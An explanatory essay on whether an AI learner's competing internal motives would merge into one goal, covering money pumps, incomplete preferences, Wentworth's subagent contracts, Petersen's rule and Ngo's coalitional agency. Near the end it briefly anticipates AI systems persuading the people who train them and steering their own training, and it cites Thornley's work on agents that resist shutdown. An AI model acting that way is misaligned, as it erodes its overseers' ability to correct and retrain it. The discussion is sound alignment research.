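A brain-like learner acquires most of its knowledge and goals during its lifetime, guided by built-in reward signals. Language models fit only part of this description. They get most of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote, and developers then train them further with rewards, which may come from human ratings or automatic checks of their answers. They have no body that gets hungry, and their connections usually stay fixed while people use them, so they can't develop a taste for something over years, as a person can. A model whose choices show hyperbolic discounting may have learned the pattern from human writing instead of developing it from its own rewards.

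The maze network is more brain-like in one way, because reward shaped all its behaviour, but it had only one reward and no changing needs. Dulberg's animals are simple, but they are the most brain-like of these learners because they had several needs and one lifetime in which to learn to meet them. The team divided one of them by hand, so studying its parts can't show whether parts form on their own. The undivided animal could be more informative, because it had one network for four needs and nobody designed it to keep them separate. Researchers could look inside that network for a separate pull towards each resource, as Turner's team did with the cheese, and check whether removing one pull leaves the others working.

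## Would a capable learner merge its competing parts into one goal?

If competing parts do form inside a learner, they may not stay separate. They often waste things that all of them could use, and a learner clever enough to notice the waste has a reason to stop it. Suppose Ruth buys an £8 bottle of wine every evening, drinks half, and pours the rest down the sink the next morning. She spends £28 a week more than someone who drinks just as much and keeps what is left. The extra spending gets her neither clearer mornings nor more wine, and she has to walk to the shop more often. Some AI safety researchers argue that a capable learner would remove every loss of this kind, and that doing so would make it a unified maximiser.

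### Money pumps and missing preferences

The argument usually starts with a money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves her worse off. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay 10p for each swap to a drink she prefers. If she starts with juice, she pays for coffee, then for tea, then for juice again. She now has the drink she started with and is 30p poorer.

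John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a chooser acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a single score if, and only if, her preferences meet four conditions. They must be complete, and they must be transitive, which rules out cycles like the one above. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options must not change which one she prefers. Finally, no outcome can be so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

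The disputed condition is completeness, because a person may neither prefer one of two options nor be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose Ruth can't decide between a job in Leeds at £40,000 and a job in Lisbon. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year in Leeds would make her prefer Leeds. If she still has no preference after the £100 is added, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

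A gap in Ruth's preferences can also cost her money. She might give up the Leeds job with the extra £100 for the one in Lisbon, since she doesn't prefer Leeds. Later, she might give up Lisbon for the Leeds job without the £100, which would leave her £100 worse off than when she started. Both swaps are consistent with her preferences, though she could also refuse either one.

### A committee with vetoes

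In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences need not cause losses, and that a committee is a natural way to picture them. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a pizza, another wants mushrooms, and each can veto any swap. The committee will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but it won't exchange pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No series of swaps can leave it worse off, because every swap has to suit every member.

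A committee like this, with enough members, can reproduce any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options. Wentworth thought this useful because the preferences of many systems depend on their history, which a single utility function handles badly. A financial market, for example, is hard to exploit, yet its holdings depend on how wealth has moved among its traders. He guessed that people, too, are more like a committee than a single maximiser.

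Vetoes fit only some inner conflicts. They could explain why a person stays for years in a job that part of her wants to leave. But they don't explain why Ruth pours the wine at eight in the evening, because a veto held by her interest in clear mornings would stop her.

A committee with vetoes also misses opportunities. Suppose Ruth has the Leeds job at £40,000, and the employer offers the same job with the extra £100 only to people working in Lisbon. If she refuses every swap that some part of her doesn't want, she never gets the £100. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), a character called J says that systems lose out in competition if others can drain their resources, but that competition gives them no similar reason to avoid preferences that depend on their history. His opponent, N, replies that systems with such preferences pass up free gains, which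 he expects very capable AI systems not to do. Wentworth later changed his mind, and credits the researcher Nate Soares with persuading him.

### How two vetoes become one ranking

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together. Their utilities are:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
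| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two men sharing a pizza get a few offers to swap it for a random one, and either of them can veto a swap. No utility function can describe the pair's preferences. They have no shared preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so a utility function would have to score all three equally. But both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these concessions replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both prefer. To balance the exchange, they can decide at random whether a concession takes effect, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

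Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. John's concession always takes effect, and David's takes effect two times in three. The table shows how often, on average, they would end up with each pizza in 64 dinners.

| | No contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 9 |
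| Sausage | 37 | 37 |
| David's average utility | 3.23 | 3.28 |
| John's average utility | 3.23 | 3.28 |

If David's concession always took effect, John's average would rise to 3.34 and David's would be only 3.25. Both would still be better off than with no contract, so they have to bargain over which contract to sign.

The contract makes the pair behave like a single maximiser. If we count David's utility twice and add John's, sausage scores 12, anchovy and pepperoni 7 each, mushroom 4 and cheese 0. Someone maximising this score would make the same swaps as the pair and would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, the choice that the random draw settles.

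Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, a randomised contract can make B more likely and A less likely without changing the chance of C. On their argument, a system that adopts every such contract ends up with preferences that a utility function can represent.

They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The members have to agree about which offers to expect. If David expected to start with an anchovy pizza, giving up his veto could only hurt him. The members also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, although evolution or a training process could do the looking ahead for them. Each member gains only about 0.05 in this example, so signing is worthwhile only if drawing up and keeping the contract takes away less than that.

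### Turning habits into one goal

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, starts with parts that, unlike Wentworth's committee members, have no explicit goals. In *Value Formation*, a learner first acquires heuristics, each of which favours some action when it detects some feature of the world. Later it acquires a general planner. The planner has no direct access to what the heuristics are for, so it has to infer this from when they become active and what happens when it follows them.

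Ruthenis gives the example of someone who feels alarmed by crunching noises in a forest at night. He can infer the goal of avoiding ambushes by noticing what the alarm protects him from. He can then pursue that goal in new ways, such as camping away from a waterfall so that he can hear his surroundings. He can also infer the broader goal of staying alive from this goal and others like it, such as escaping fights he can't win. Ruthenis expects the process to continue until the learner has combined all its goals into one.

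He expects this for several reasons. A learner whose heuristics take turns in control will work against its own past and future actions. Checking a long list of rules before every action is slow, which could be fatal in a fight. A single goal also applies in situations that none of the heuristics covers, and training might reward the learner directly for combining its goals.

These are good reasons for a learner to summarise its habits, but many different summaries would fit the same habits. Someone who feared pain or disliked surprises might react to the noise in the same way. Ruthenis also accepts that some goals can't be merged into anything simpler. A taste for ice cream and a taste for diamonds might only combine as a weighted sum, though a learner with fixed weights would still be maximising one goal. His account protects the parts less than a contract does, because the planner can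 overrule them. For example, someone who is sure a forest has no predators can ignore the alarm.

Some people who think that learners begin as bundles of motives also expect those motives to merge. In an online discussion, a defender of shard theory, which holds that rewards strengthen separate motives, granted that many such minds would come to maximise expected utility. If someone who cares about dogs and diamonds daydreams about dogs at work and so ends up with fewer of both, both motives would gain from a way of deciding that prevented this. But the motives would choose the utility function, so they would reject one whose results they could foresee and disliked, such as filling the universe with tiny dog-like and diamond-like shapes. The other participant asked whether the motives would be clever enough to foresee such results, and whether competition would give them time to.

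### Avoiding losses without a full ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the claim that avoiding losses requires having one goal. He points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses, so the argument needs some other reason to think that incomplete preferences lead to them. He also proposes that a person with preferential gaps can protect herself from money pumps by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If Ruth has given up the Leeds job with the extra £100, she refuses the Leeds job without it. Following the rule never requires her to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the Leeds job to the one in Lisbon.

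Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments, objects that the rule makes Ruth's choice depend on an option that no longer exists. Once she is in Lisbon, she can only stay or take the Leeds job at £40,000, and she has no preference between the two. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is discussing what is rational, while his own question is what advanced artificial agents would do. Such agents might easily remember what they had turned down, and most people also let their past affect their choices.

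Thornley defends incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that neither resist being shut down nor try to cause it. A system with complete preferences would have to be exactly indifferent between running for a short time and running for a long time, and any small improvement to either option would end that indifference. A system with incomplete preferences could instead have a preferential gap between the two, a lack of preference that would survive such improvements.

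Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, an agent compares whole plans and may follow any plan unless it strictly prefers another. If Ruth can get the extra £100 only by going to Lisbon and coming back, she prefers that plan to staying in Leeds at £40,000, so she rules out staying. She may still go to Lisbon and remain there. Petersen proves that, under fairly broad assumptions, an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

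Such an agent might still fill in its preferences gradually, because each choice limits what it can do next. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows its choices in advance, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then carries it out. He likens this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. Some trammelling can occur if the agent later meets options it had never considered, but Petersen proves a permanent limit on how much.

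One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule just does all the trammelling at the start. In the pizza example, suppose one agent has both David's and John's utilities and prefers a plan only if it is better on both. Vetoing gives it 3.23 on each and the contract gives it 3.28 on each, so the rule requires it to reject vetoing. On this point, Wentworth and Lorell's argument leads to the same conclusion. But the agent still can't rank several of the remaining plans against one another, including the two contracts, so it picks one arbitrarily. It then acts on something close to a single ranking of pizzas, although it might be unable to compare new options it hadn't foreseen.

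Other critics say that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, we could build an equally capable and often simpler agent without gaps. If they are right, Petersen has shown that a learner could safely keep its gaps, but not that training would be likely to preserve them.

### Who gets the cake?

In the pizza example, the merged chooser maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities. John Harsanyi proved that any group does this if the group and its members all maximise expected utility and the group always respects its members' unanimous preferences.

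In 2025 Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, argued that merging agents into one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities can serve them badly. In his example, Alice and Bob want only cake, and each values every extra cake as much as the last. If there are ten cakes and the merged agent gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.51 and Bob's 0.49, Alice gets all ten, because each cake adds more to the total when she has it. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so the smallest bribe could sway it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also want to break the deal.

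The example depends on each extra cake being worth as much as the last. If each person instead valued n cakes at √n, a merged agent that weighted them equally would give them five each, for a total value of 4.47, compared with 3.16 for giving all ten to one person.

A merger can suit both people even if each extra cake is as appealing as the last. Suppose they have £10 between them, and cakes will cost one of them £1 and the other £2, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the money equally, each gets either five cakes or two and a half, an average of 3.75. If they agree in advance to spend it all on whoever pays £1, that person gets ten cakes and the other none, so each gets five on average.

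Ngo's main answer is that such deals work only under ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to misreport their costs, and whoever ended up with no cake would have a reason to back out. An economic theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 supports his worry about honesty. It shows that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, no voluntary procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside money. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the most efficient procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's.

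Ruth's interest in wine could similarly exaggerate what it would lose by giving up Tuesdays. But parts of one mind may be less able than strangers to deceive one another. Dulberg and colleagues' simulated animals added up their modules' estimates, and no module had learned to inflate its estimates to get the action it favored.

### Auctions and votes

Ngo proposes that the parts agree on a way of making decisions in which honesty is each part's best strategy. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. For a mind with many parts, he suggests different procedures for predicting, acting and evaluating.

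The parts would combine their predictions through a market, in which a part that spots a mistake can profit from correcting it. They would choose actions by auction, with each part bidding for the right to carry out its plan and the winner receiving the reward that follows. If Ruth's interest in wine expects a reward of 6 from the evening and her interest in sleep expects 8, the interest in sleep can win by bidding just over 6. The interest in wine could win by bidding 9, but it would lose 3 and have less to spend on later evenings. However, an auction requires a common currency, and the modular learners described earlier showed how hard it is to find one for conflicting goals.

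The parts would settle disagreements about values by each voting for an outcome, and one vote drawn at random would decide. Suppose two parts have equal votes, each values its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and both value some compromise at 7. Voting for their favourites gives each an average of 5, while each gets 7 if both vote for the compromise. Ruth's rule of drinking only on Saturdays could be a compromise of this kind. Ngo admits that parts could gain by starting with extreme demands, which would push the others into larger concessions.

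He describes these ideas as vague and tentative. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a more precise way to analyze when parts gain by combining. It represents each agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes and a measure of its welfare. To combine agents, we raise each one's probabilities to a power that reflects its influence, multiply the results for each outcome, and rescale the products to add up to 1.

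Suppose Ruth's interest in company, on its own, would lead to drinks with a friend 50 per cent of the time, tea with the friend 40 per cent and an evening alone 10 per cent. Her interest in rest would lead to an evening alone 50 per cent of the time, tea 40 per cent and drinks 10 per cent. Each interest values tea at 4, its own most likely outcome at 1 and the remaining outcome at 0. If the two have equal influence, the combined probabilities are about 47 per cent for tea and 26 per cent each for drinks and an evening alone. Tea becomes more likely because both interests give it a substantial probability. Each interest's expected welfare rises from 2.10 to 2.15.

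One of the paper's theorems proves that examples like this exist for any number of agents from two upwards, but not how common they are or whether training would produce them. The combined probabilities also describe the behaviour of a single agent, so parts that all benefit from combining may be hard to detect from outside.

### What merging would take

Parts can merge by contract only if they can easily make agreements and keep them. In the pizza example, two people could sign a contract and rely on each other to honour it, but no court enforces agreements within a mind. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo accepts that his own theory also faces this problem. Later parts may want to break a deal that earlier, less knowledgeable parts made. He hopes they will keep it because a part that breaks old promises has reason to expect its successors to break its own, much as Ainslie's successive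 selves protect their personal rules.

The parts also have to last. Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves, though he concedes this is less plausible for smaller parts. If a learner's parts are all like hunger or a rat's habit, they can't bargain, whether to merge or to form a stable coalition. Even a part that can plan may lose its goal as the learner's knowledge grows. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is to reach heaven. If he learns there is no heaven, he has to give up the goal or replace it with something similar, such as avoiding torture while he is alive.

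Finally, something has to be able to change the learner. The parts of a neural network don't control how training adjusts its connections. Ngo expects this to change as AI systems help produce their own training data, persuade the people who train them, or influence what they learn by choosing what to explore and think about.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't require the parts to have this power, because training itself could fill in missing preferences if it included situations where the gaps led to worse results. A learner that never had to choose between anchovy and pepperoni would be under no pressure to rank them. Comparing every pair of options also takes computation, so a learner with limited resources might do better to skip some comparisons.

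### A stage of weak will

Merging might also take a long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander predicts that AI systems may have weak wills before they become single-minded. In his account, training first produces quick reflexes that are good enough for the task. A planning ability develops later, on top of the reflexes, and at first does worse than they do at most things. The system therefore needs some way to choose between them, and it will mostly follow the reflexes. With enough training it should learn to rely more on the planner, but it could still follow the reflexes in some situations.

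In Daw and colleagues' model, by contrast, habit takes over from planning. The two accounts are compatible because the rats in Daw's model could already plan and had to learn about a particular lever, whereas Alexander's AI has to learn how to plan. A system could learn to plan after its first reflexes, then form new habits in each task it practises.

As with Sotala's subagents, this would be akrasia only if the planner's judgment counted as the system's own. Alexander suggests that people may identify with the planning part of their minds, though he isn't sure. His prediction about the reflexes is easier to test. If he is right, they should override a system's plans most often in situations like those of its early training, and less often as its planning improves.
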